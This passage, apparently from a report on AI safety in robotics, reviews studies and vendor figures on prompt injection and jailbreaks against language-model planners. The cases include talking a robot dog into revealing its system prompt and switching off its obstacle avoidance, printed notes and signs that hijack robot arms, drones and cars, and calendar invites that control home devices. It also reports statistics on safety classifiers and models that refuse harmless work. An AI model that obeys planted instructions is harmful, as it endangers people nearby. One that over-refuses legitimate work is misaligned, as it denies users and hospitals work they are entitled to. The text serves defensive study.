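The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts.

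An average success rate can hide large differences between situations. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios, but all the successes were in one.

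The success rate in that scenario was 7.5%, so 100 attempts would almost always include a success. An operator whose robot works in conditions like those of the other 13 scenarios may be quite safe, but one whose robot works in conditions like the fourteenth faces a risk about 14 times the published average. Operators can't tell from the average which of these cases applies to them.

How much an attacker gains by repeating an attack depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose that a visitor tapes up a notice on a hospital ward and a robot passes it 20 times a day for a week. If each of the 140 readings has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the robot, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. If instead one notice in a hundred works nearly every time and the other 99 never work, the visitor's chance stays near 1% however long the notice hangs there, and he can improve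 it only by writing a different notice.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also underestimate the risk when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini had a success rate of zero, so a calculation that assumes independence would predict no successes after any number of attempts. Yet Nasr and colleagues' program broke the same model in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 tries where it succeeded. When the program was learning to attack Data Sentinel, nearly all its first attempts failed, but it then found a few that partly worked and improved rapidly from there.

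Attackers also learn from each other. Someone who starts with an attack that another person has already perfected may succeed on the first attempt, so the published single-attempt rate, which is an average over many attacks, is far too low for them. The 63% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who keeps repeating a bad idea and too low for one who learns from failures.

### What the newest models resist

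Resistance to prompt injection improved a great deal in 2026, at least in the models whose makers publish figures. In the computer-use test without safeguards, the success rate of a single attempt fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 in February to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 in May and 0.54% for Opus 5 in July. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.6, half against Opus 4.8 and one in fourteen against Opus 5. Details of the test may have changed between releases, but such changes are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold fall in the single-attempt rate.

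In Anthropic's evaluation of web browsing, testers made ten prompt injection attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With extended reasoning but no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With auto mode, which combines a check on incoming text with a classifier that can block the model's actions, none succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's article on this result has an optimistic title, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

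With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios at 95% confidence. Attempts within one scenario add less information because they tend to succeed or fail together. The result also covers only one company's product in one kind of task, and Rehberger attacked auto mode in a coding task a few weeks later.

More capable models were not necessarily more resistant to attack. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browsing attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. This is evidence against OpenAI's expectation that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation by itself. The difference more likely comes from how Anthropic trained each model, though this can't be confirmed from the card.

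On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, and eight times as likely against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, published these figures. They were difficult to check against the other companies' results because only Anthropic gave success rates for repeated attempts, according to a mid-year comparison by VentureBeat. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks, and Google's card for Gemini 3 had no injection test.

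Better evidence came in December, when Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, giving way within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself. It also develops tests with Nvidia, but favouritism seems unlikely because Nvidia's model came last.

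Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. A hospital might prefer such a model for its robot so that patients' names and pictures stay in the building. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, points out that buyers who host the model themselves depend on whatever resistance to attacks it already has.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten small open models with five defences that need no retraining. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long, elaborate prompts consistently got past them. Some models responded to an attack with no output, which the team counts as safe. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but if a hospital robot's planner went silent while its arm was holding a cup of tea over a bed, someone would need to have decided in advance what the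 arm should do.

### Classifiers and the work they refuse

One defence against jailbreaks is to put classifiers around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. When one of Fable's classifiers flags a request as high-risk, an older and less capable Claude model answers it instead, so the user still gets a reply but not the stronger model's knowledge.

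Safeguards also block legitimate requests. At the launch of the first version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the company had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early tests of Fable 5.2, the classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than in the previous version, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the earlier blocks did nothing for safety.

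Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because people disagree about what counts as breaking the safeguards. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, as one would expect if most single attempts fail but persistent attackers can still succeed.

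The models' own refusals also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests for coding help and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects, running each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 89%, but helped with 99.8% of the legitimate ones. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model refuses too much. The newer Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

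Opus 5 was about thirteen times as resistant to injections as Opus 4.8 in the computer-use test, but the two models had almost the same scores on these coding requests. So greater resistance to injection need not mean more refusals. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, by contrast, gained a little resistance and lost up to half of the legitimate work. Training the model itself seems better than adding filters, if the buyer can get a model from a company that does it well.

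Even a small rate of false alarms adds up on a ward. If the robot makes 60 deliveries a day and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, staff deal with about four false alarms a week, or 219 a year. If someone attacks the robot once a year and the filter catches it, 219 of the 220 alarms are false, and nurses would soon learn to press the override button.

Anthropic says that the two layers of auto mode fail independently. If that were exactly true, their miss rates would multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But a single plausible sentence may fool both layers, and then the second adds little. The combined rate therefore has to be measured by testing both layers together. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, the incoming check alone cut the success rate of attempts on Opus 5 from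 0.56% to 0.18%, but on Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

### Whether a higher price is enough

Defenders of the current approach reasonably argue that an imperfect defence is still useful if it makes most attackers give up or go elsewhere, as a better lock does with burglars. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks on ChatGPT's browser agent harder. To find new attacks before outsiders do, it uses a model that can practise on a copy of the agent and use the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't obtain. Anthropic says its tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and is more likely to be noticed with each failed attempt.

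In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, most of the published defences made attacks only slightly harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries needed to succeed rose from 13 to between 14 and 46, and a program can make 46 tries in minutes. Their contest paid $20,000 for 40 broken challenges, or $500 each, about the same as the bounties OpenAI offered when it hired people to break its models. Opus 5 is much harder to attack, but in the coding test the attacker still broke 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each without safeguards, and 4 of 40 with the incoming check.

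Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack needs. In encryption, each extra binary digit in a key doubles the work of someone who tries every key and adds almost none for the owner, so the defender can make the attacker's work astronomically large. Nobody has found a comparable setting for a language model. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which a cluster of computers can beat in a day doesn't offer that kind of security. This seems right, though needing a day on a cluster would still deter a casual attacker.

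An attacker may also have to pay to develop an attack only once, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. Some attacks also work on other models, and Gray Swan collected 1,130 that did. If it costs $50,000 to find a sentence that works on one make of ward robot and hospitals own 10,000 of them, the attack costs $5 per robot. The maker can retrain the model once it learns of the sentence, as OpenAI does, so the attack may not work for long. How long it works depends on how quickly hospitals report attacks and install updates, which functional safety engineers will want to check first.

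Detection is the strongest part of the case for these defences, and it works best when attackers have to practise on the real system. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can monitor accounts that send thousands of suspicious prompts and close them. An attacker who has practised on his own copy of an open-weight model can arrive at a hospital ward with a notice whose injected instructions already work, so the hospital's logs contain only one attempt.

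## Experiments on robots, vehicles and connected homes

For an attacker to injure someone through a language model, the model must output a command that the machine's software recognises, the software must carry it out, and the machine must be near a person when it moves. Most experiments on robots stop after the model's output but some go further, so a 90% success rate can mean different things in different studies.

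### Talking a robot into breaking its rules

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, attacked three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, an NVIDIA driving model that takes a short video and a written question and writes a driving plan. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o as its planner. The team knew how that system worked but could influence it only by typing to the planner. The Go2, a robot dog that Unitree sells to the public, passes spoken requests to an OpenAI model, probably GPT-3.5, and the team could only talk to it.

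The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as driving into pedestrians, blocking an emergency exit or entering a forbidden zone, and tried each task five times. Plain requests succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts on Dolphins, 1 of 35 on the Jackal and 3 of 35 on the Go2. RoboPAIR, a program that revises a request up to ten times and checks whether the robot's software could execute the result, succeeded in all 35 attempts on each system. The reported 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can revise requests, and to seven tasks per system.

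To attack the Go2 robot dog, the team first got it to reveal its system prompt. The program then revised its request by testing it on OpenAI's models, given the same prompt, and the team read the final version aloud to the robot.

Cruder methods did nearly as well. When the team asked again in vaguer terms after a refusal, they succeeded in 35 of 35 attempts on Dolphins, 32 of 35 on the Jackal and 34 of 35 on the Go2. Robey and colleagues wonder whether a program like theirs is necessary. An older program, written for attacking chatbots, succeeded only 9, 5 and 17 times on the same systems, because it often produced stories and explanations, or called functions that the robot didn't have. Robots therefore have some accidental protection against attacks copied from chatbots, but they lose it once the attacker knows the names of their functions.

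The three systems also did different things when an attack succeeded. Dolphins wrote plans but did not drive a vehicle. In the published example with the Jackal, the robot inspected a laboratory and chose a spot near a seated person as the best place for a bomb. With the Go2, the team counted an attempt as successful only if the robot dog physically did what they had asked. For the bomb-delivery task, it had to walk forward one metre and sit down. Walking and sitting are harmless in themselves, so a model trained to refuse harmful movements would have had no reason to refuse unless it knew what was on the dog's back.

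One of the Go2's functions turned off its obstacle avoidance. The team got the model to call this function before making the robot dog walk forward, so the dog would collide with anything in its path. The obstacle avoidance worked properly, but the model was allowed to turn it off.

A few months earlier, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BADROBOT*, assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can only speak to the robot. They wrote 277 requests for harmful physical acts and tested them on several published methods of controlling robots with language models, and on a real robot arm they built to a common design. Jailbreaks collected from chatbot users mostly failed. When one worked, the robot typically talked as if it would do harm but didn't move.

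Their most useful finding for designers is that when a planner outputs a sentence for the user and a separate command for the machine, it can refuse a request in the sentence and still carry it out in the command. In one exchange, GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to attack a person with a knife. It apologized and refused in the sentence, but its command moved the knife to the person. Someone listening to such a robot would hear it refuse, and software that screened only the sentence would also record a refusal, so a check has to examine the command that goes to the motors.

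Both of these studies used models that are now very old. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated RoboPAIR and three attacks from BadRobot on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the planner behind Boston Dynamics' inspection tool. They used 500 pictures from existing collections of robot and driving scenes and 90 that an image generator made for the test. Each picture came with a harmful and a harmless instruction, and the model could answer only "okay" or "deny".

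Without any attack, Google's model, which was built specifically for robots, denied 88.4% of the harmful instructions and accepted 97.6% of the harmless ones. Four general-purpose models denied more of the harmful instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied the most, at 98.3%.

The strongest attack, which describes a harmful act without naming the harm, succeeded on 29% to 99% of pictures, depending on the collection. RoboPAIR succeeded on 17% to 81%, below the 100% it reached in 2024, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The model is newer, and a reply of "okay" is a much weaker sign of danger than a robot dog walking into someone. But Yeke and colleagues ran the attacks with their original settings, and an attacker who adapted them to this model might do better.

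The attack that exploits mismatches between a robot's words and its commands succeeded on only 1% to 30% of pictures. This is probably weak evidence about whether newer planners have fixed the mismatch, because a model that answers with one word issues no separate command that could contradict its answer.

Yeke and colleagues also tested two defences, a safety prompt from Google and a guard system called RoboGuard. Across the four attacks and all 590 pictures, the model denied an average of about 59% of the harmful requests without a defence, 66% with the prompt and 65% with the guard. With the prompt, the strongest attack still succeeded on every picture in three of the six collections.

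### Harmful orders without any trick

Many models obey harmful orders without a jailbreak. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 language models control a robot in a simulated hospital room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. Each model could call eleven skills, such as going to a place or picking up an object. No robot moved, but a program confirmed each call as if a robot had carried it out.

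Each model received 270 harmful orders, with no attempt to disguise them. These included pushing a patient out of bed, stealing controlled drugs and giving one patient medication labelled for another. A response counted as a violation if it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

On average, the models committed a violation in response to 54.4% of the orders, ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models. The Claude models averaged 13.5%, Gemini 28.0%, GPT 36.9% and Meta's Llama 80.7%. Newer models tended to do better than older ones, and larger open-weight models better than smaller ones.

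Models with extra medical training were no safer overall. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 of them with the general models they were built from, and only seven were safer. A hospital that buys a "medical" model for its robot therefore shouldn't assume that the model was trained to refuse to harm patients.

They also rewrote every order as a harmless one, to see whether the safer models were simply refusing everything. Overall they were not. The average model refused 11.9% of the harmless orders, and this had no clear connection with how often it obeyed harmful ones. But among the Claude models, and separately among the Gemini models, the versions that committed the fewest violations refused the most harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%, rates that would probably leave a ward robot mostly unused.

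For the 17 models with the most violations, adding reminders to act responsibly lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of the harmless orders, up from 7.0%.

The 54.4% average does not predict the rate in a particular hospital, because it gives small and outdated models the same weight as the best ones and the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. The orders also vary in how clearly they are wrong. One tells the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply on a patient's life-support machine, which the dataset lists under unauthorised manipulation of devices. It might be a proper order from a doctor, at least if the robot is allowed to touch the machine. Orders about devices and about delaying help in an emergency were among those that models obeyed most often, and some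 of that may be due to missing information about the speaker.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the orders, GPT-5 confirmed that they were unethical, and GPT-5.4 graded the responses. Nakao and Takemoto's own judgments broadly matched the grades, but they checked only 45 of the 19,440 responses by hand. Still, the differences between the best and worst models are too large for grading errors to explain.

### Signs that steer drones and cars

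An attacker who can't speak to a machine may still be able to put a sign in front of its camera. Burbano and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, InternVL2.5 8B, in three tasks: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding a car's next manoeuvre, and finding a police car with a second drone. The attacker could not touch the machine or its software, but knew its task and system prompt and could practise on the model beforehand.

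The team developed each sign with one set of pictures and tested it on held-back pictures. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 71% of the new landing pictures, 82% of the driving pictures and 91% of the tracking pictures, and almost never did so without a sign. InternVL gave it for 52%, 51% and 67% with a sign, but also for 22%, 33% and 15% without one. In the driving test, the sign therefore added only about 18 percentage points to InternVL's rate, and the rest was the model's own poor judgment. The paper reports success rates of up to 93% in its conclusion and up to 95.5% in its introduction, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 92.5%.

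Crude signs often failed. When somebody held up a sign telling the car to go while pedestrians were crossing, GPT-4o chose to stop. When the team chose a sign's wording carefully but did not optimise its appearance, GPT-4o picked the wrong roof in 25.5% of the landing pictures. When the team also optimised the appearance, the figure rose to 72.8%. Someone who can test many versions of a sign on the same model is thus a greater threat than a passer-by with a marker pen, and needs no more contact with the drone.

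The signs also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so people nearby might not understand them. In one driving scene with a real stop sign, the model chose to stop, but it chose to turn left after the team added its own sign.

The team also tested the landing task over whole flights in a simulator with two roofs, one of them covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. When a sign on the debris-covered roof falsely described it as safe, without giving any order, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though height, angle and lighting kept changing.

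Burbano and colleagues also tested a small real car. They parked another vehicle in its way, so the correct command was to stop, and put a printed sign on or beside the obstacle. GPT-4o output a command to proceed for 4.3% of the camera images without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the corresponding figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o generated an explanation that included the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

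This test included real paper, poor lighting and a real lens, which many other tests leave out. But it measured the model's answers to photographs the team took from the car in various positions, so 92.5% is the rate of wrong commands, not collisions.

### Printed notes beside a robot arm

Signs don't need careful optimisation if the model tends to follow them. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) took overhead photographs of a table with a robot arm, three coloured baskets, and plastic fruit and vegetables. They laid a printed note below the baskets and asked three models where the arm should put a piece of fruit. The correct answer was always the blue basket. They tested 20 hostile notes and one friendly greeting with three table layouts and three task wordings, and ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials.

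The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The greeting never changed the answer. The team had set the models to give the most probable answer each time, so the ten runs of each combination mostly repeated one result. The 1,800 hostile trials per model are therefore closer to 180 separate observations, enough to show that Qwen behaved differently from the other two.

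Success rates varied widely between notes. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked on any model. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a safety system or the robot's own software worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini and 6% to 13% on Qwen, depending on how the team worded the task. A visitor who picked the best note would therefore do far better than the 27% average.

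GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator's task spelled out the whole sorting rule. Notes that proposed a different rule had no effect under the two shorter tasks, but worked in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini when the operator had stated a rule for them to replace. This suggests that adding "medicine goes only to the named patient" to the ward robot's system prompt might give an attacker a rule to replace, though sorting fruit is a very different task from handing out tablets.

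In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The models had usually registered both the operator's request and the note, then explained why the note took priority, so better text recognition would not have helped.

In about 30% of the failed attacks on Gemini, the model mentioned the note and rejected it, while GPT-4o's answers to failed attacks mostly didn't mention it. Samarakoon and colleagues think that Qwen also resisted mainly because it gave little attention to text in the picture, and that a more conspicuous note might work better on it. By their own count, Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in a fifth of the failed attacks, which contradicts their claim that it complied whenever it mentioned the note. Their program sorted the models' explanations by keywords, and an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

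They then tried three simple defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| A warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software that covers all text in the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are reductions of 75% to 100%, with no loss of performance on the sorting task. But that task didn't require reading. The ward robot has to read labels, so covering all text isn't an option, and a warning to ignore text in the scene could make it ignore a label showing that the box is for somebody else. Even with the warning, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time under the most detailed task wording.

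Nobody rewrote the notes to get past the defences. In Nasr and colleagues' experience with office software, attackers who could adapt beat defences that had looked almost perfect, which is a reason to treat the low figures in the table as the best case. Covering the text is the exception, because a note can't affect the model if the software finds and covers all of its text.

### One robot reads, another acts

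Hospitals and warehouses often run several robots under one control system. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested attacks on this kind of setup in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini planned for one, two or three robots. The attacker wanted a robot to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave and close the door. The control software couldn't read text in pictures, so the team inserted the planted text directly into the robot's task or its list of observations. They point out that errors in reading a real sign would lower the success rate, so their results are an upper limit.

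With a single robot, the attacker achieved at least part of his goal in 54 of 80 runs. In ten of those runs the robot also finished its proper task, so a supervisor who checked only whether the work was done would have missed the attack. In 20 of the other 26 runs the robot achieved neither goal, but the attack was not always to blame, since the robot finished this task only seven times in ten without any attack.

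Longer attacks were harder to sustain. When the planted text was among the robot's observations, the robot completed on average 63% of the two-step attack and 15% of the four-step one. Text planted in the task itself worked better for the four-step attack, because the part of the software that divides the work into steps included the attacker's steps in its plan.

With two robots, the team planted text only in the first robot's observations, and the second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs. When they planted the text in the second robot's observations instead, the first robot never did anything harmful. With three robots, text planted in the first robot's observations reached each of the other two in three of five runs, and text planted in the last robot's observations reached neither of the others.

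The control software caused this by sending all the robots' observations to the model in one prompt, always in the same order. The planted text was therefore already in the context window when the model chose the first robot's action and then the second's. The model also divided the work, so the first robot mostly kept putting food in the fridge and performed 0.6 harmful actions per run, while the second performed 2.0.

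If two ward robots shared a planner in this way, the first might drive past a visitor's false notice and cause the second to deliver the wrong box. The second robot's camera recording would contain no notice, and the first robot's record would show normal work. An investigator would need the complete prompt, including both robots' observations, to find the cause.

Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the harmful actions but did not eliminate them. The robots were still connected through a shared memory and task list.

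With only five runs per condition, even a robot that misbehaves every time could have a true misbehavior rate as low as 55%. The pattern is more convincing than the percentages, because the order of the prompt is a plausible cause and the pattern appeared with both two and three robots.

Planted text has also controlled real devices in a home. For *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the owner later asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming appointments, it read the invitation, and the researchers could make it switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in an apartment. The attacker needed only the owner's email address, and the commands reached the devices through the same functions that the owner used. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, which added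 protections. Turning on a boiler is usually a nuisance, but the demonstration used a product that many people already had, whereas most of the robot studies used laboratory set-ups.

### What counted as success

The robot and vehicle studies differ in what the attacker could do, what the researchers counted, and whether anything moved:

| Study and system | Attacker's access | Number of trials | What counted as success | What moved |
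|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins driving model | Full access to the model | 35 | A dangerous driving plan | Nothing |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal wheeled robot | Typed requests, partial knowledge of the system | 35 | The robot's actions served the harmful task | The robot, in a laboratory |
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 robot dog | Spoken requests | 35 | The dog physically did it | The dog |
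| Zhang and colleagues, several control methods and a robot arm | Spoken requests | 277 different requests | A harmful action in place of a refusal | The arm, in part of the tests |
| Yeke and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Control of the user's request | 590 pictures for each attack | The answer "okay" | Nothing |
| Nakao and Takemoto, 72 models | Plain orders | 270 per model | A breach of medical ethics, as judged by GPT-5.4 | Nothing |
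| Burbano and colleagues, drones and cars | A sign in view of the camera | Over 100 pictures, plus simulated flights | The attacker's chosen answer or landing place | Nothing in the scored tests |
| Samarakoon and colleagues, robot arm | A printed note | 5,670 | The attacker's chosen object and basket | Nothing |
| Nagaraja and colleagues, kitchen robots | Text inserted into the software | 5 per attack condition | Harmful steps completed in the simulator | Simulated robots |

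A wrong answer from the model is a good predictor of a wrong movement if the software in between carries out whatever the model outputs. The software in the simulated kitchen nearly did this. Almost every harmful action the model attempted succeeded, and the few failures came from physical constraints, such as a robot being too far from an object. A real machine may also fail because its arm drops the knife or its wheels slip, and it may have speed limits and sensors that stop it. Apart from the Go2's obstacle avoidance, these experiments provide almost no evidence of how such protections would have performed.

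The results would probably look better if the studies had all tested today's best models. Three of them targeted GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. None of the studies of planted signs and notes used a model released in 2026, the year the strongest models became much harder to hijack, at least in tests with web pages and office software. That improvement may not carry over to signs in a corridor, because a robot has to follow some of them. The jailbreak and refusal tests did include models from 2026, and their results were better than in 2024 but far from reassuring.

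The lack of persistent attackers has the opposite effect. Samarakoon and colleagues used a fixed list of notes, and Nagaraja and colleagues used a fixed set of five approaches. Only RoboPAIR and the optimised signs involved repeated attempts to improve an attack, and these two produced most of the highest success rates.

Yeke and colleagues also drew on reports of real malfunctions and accidents to decide which harms to test. These include a study of 14 years of problems with surgical robots in the United States, a news report linking a woman's death in Michigan to an industrial robot, and a lawsuit by a Tesla worker who said a robot had knocked him unconscious. The reports show that robots can kill people without an attacker, but none describes someone hijacking a language model, so they can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would try or succeed.

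## Why a small chance of hijack is a different matter when people can be hurt

Nobody was hurt in these experiments, and most of them stopped at a wrong command. The case for treating a hijacked robot as a danger to people therefore rests on an argument:

1. An attacker can hijack the language model.
2. A hijacked model's output is whatever the attacker chooses.
3. The attacker can therefore do anything the machine's actuators allow.
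4. Some of those things injure people.
5. So nobody's safety may depend on the model behaving as intended.

### Testing the argument

The evidence is strongest for the claim that an attacker can hijack the model. Adaptive attackers beat almost every published defence they tried, and some attacks succeeded even against the models that resisted best in 2026. No one has proved that this must always be so, but the argument holds without a proof. A hospital buying a robot today needs to know whether an attacker could hijack the robot's model, and no test can rule that out.

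An attacker who hijacks a model doesn't always control everything it does. In the simulated kitchen, planted text often achieved only part of the attack, and many of the notes beside robot arms changed nothing. An attacker may get part of what he wants, or something that neither he nor the owner intended. A partial hijack can still hurt someone. On a hospital ward, a robot that abandons an attacker's plan halfway may leave a cup of hot tea on the edge of a bed. Since designers can't predict how much control an attacker will gain, they should plan for complete control as the worst case, without assuming it is the likely outcome.

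The actuators limit what an attacker can do, and the software between the model and the motors usually limits it further. The ward robot's planner can call only five skills, so it can't make the arm swing at full speed unless one of those skills does that. The robot's clumsiness also limits the attacker. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, published research typically reports that general-purpose robot models succeed at 80 to 90% of tasks in controlled tests. An attacker's plan that strung together five such tasks, each with an 85% chance of success, would work about 44% of the time. But causing harm often takes less skill than helping, since spilling tea is easier than serving it, and companies are spending billions to make robots less clumsy. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that the notion of safety must become more nuanced as robots become more capable.

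Some of the available actions can almost certainly injure people. At 1.2 metres per second, the 80 kg ward robot carries about as much energy as a 6 kg weight dropped from one metre. Injury doesn't always take force. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes tests in which language models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on these aids compared that to breaking their leg. The research dates from 2024, so newer models may do better, but the ward robot could take away someone's mobility aid with "pick up" and "drive to a place", gently and well within its speed limit.

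The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these four premises, because they show only that injury is possible. The argument also needs a premise about how often the failure happens and who can know it. A bus driver can fall asleep at the wheel, but people still take buses, partly because long experience shows how rarely this happens. If nobody can say how often an attacker will hijack a robot's model, the people around the robot have no such basis for relying on it.

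### Harm that nobody can take back

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, contrasts a failure of judgment in a text interface, which produces a typo or an invented fact, with one in the physical world, which may be irreversible. This understates the harm that text systems can do. Nobody can recall a leaked patient record, and a resignation letter that an agent has sent to the chief executive is awkward to explain. But most software failures have a remedy. Companies restore databases from backups and banks reverse payments. A company can therefore release an imperfect chatbot and correct it as problems appear, whereas correcting a robot does not undo the injuries it has already caused.

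The people at risk may also have had no say in using the robot. Someone who types into a chatbot has at least chosen to use it. The patient in bed 12 may be asleep when the robot comes in, and she can't avoid it by moving to another ward. The hospital chose the robot and saves staff time, but she bears part of the risk. Barez notes that courts have not yet applied existing product liability and consumer law to such injuries. The blame might fall on the person who gave the spoken command, the company that built the machine or the firm that trained the model. Until regulators settle this, he expects market pressure to favour fast deployment over careful engineering.

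Connecting a model to a robot also removes a person who might have refused. When a model only produces text, somebody has to act on it, and that person has many chances to hesitate, get bored or think better of it. A robot's software carries out the next command as soon as it arrives. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami's airport and instructed him to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. According to the lawsuit, he got tired of waiting for the truck and went home.

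Finally, copies of a robot can fail together because they share a model's weaknesses. A weakness that has caused no harm for years could injure people in many places within a day. Makers may get no warning. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects many of them to run the model on the robot itself, to avoid delays and lost connections. Those makers would have no central server where they could notice someone testing attacks.

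### Danger that depends on the room

Whether a robot's movement is dangerous often depends on what is nearby. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need safeguards that take this context into account. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives an example in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026): a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The piece contrasts this with chatbots, for which a request for bomb-building instructions is dangerous whoever makes it.

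The danger of a text request can also depend on context, as in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, so the contrast with chatbots is less sharp than this suggests. With text, the missing information is mostly the user's purpose. A robot's model may lack that and also need to track where everybody's hands are, which changes from second to second. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same hallway may call for different driving when it is crowded or when there is an emergency. A rule that normally keeps the ward robot out of everyone's way might make it block a resuscitation team during an emergency.

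*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how well models use information about their surroundings in eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. In each task, the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs cooling in the fridge, but the laboratory's records show that one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture and that the fridge is for reagents only. Each model received the same information in six settings, ranging from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm.

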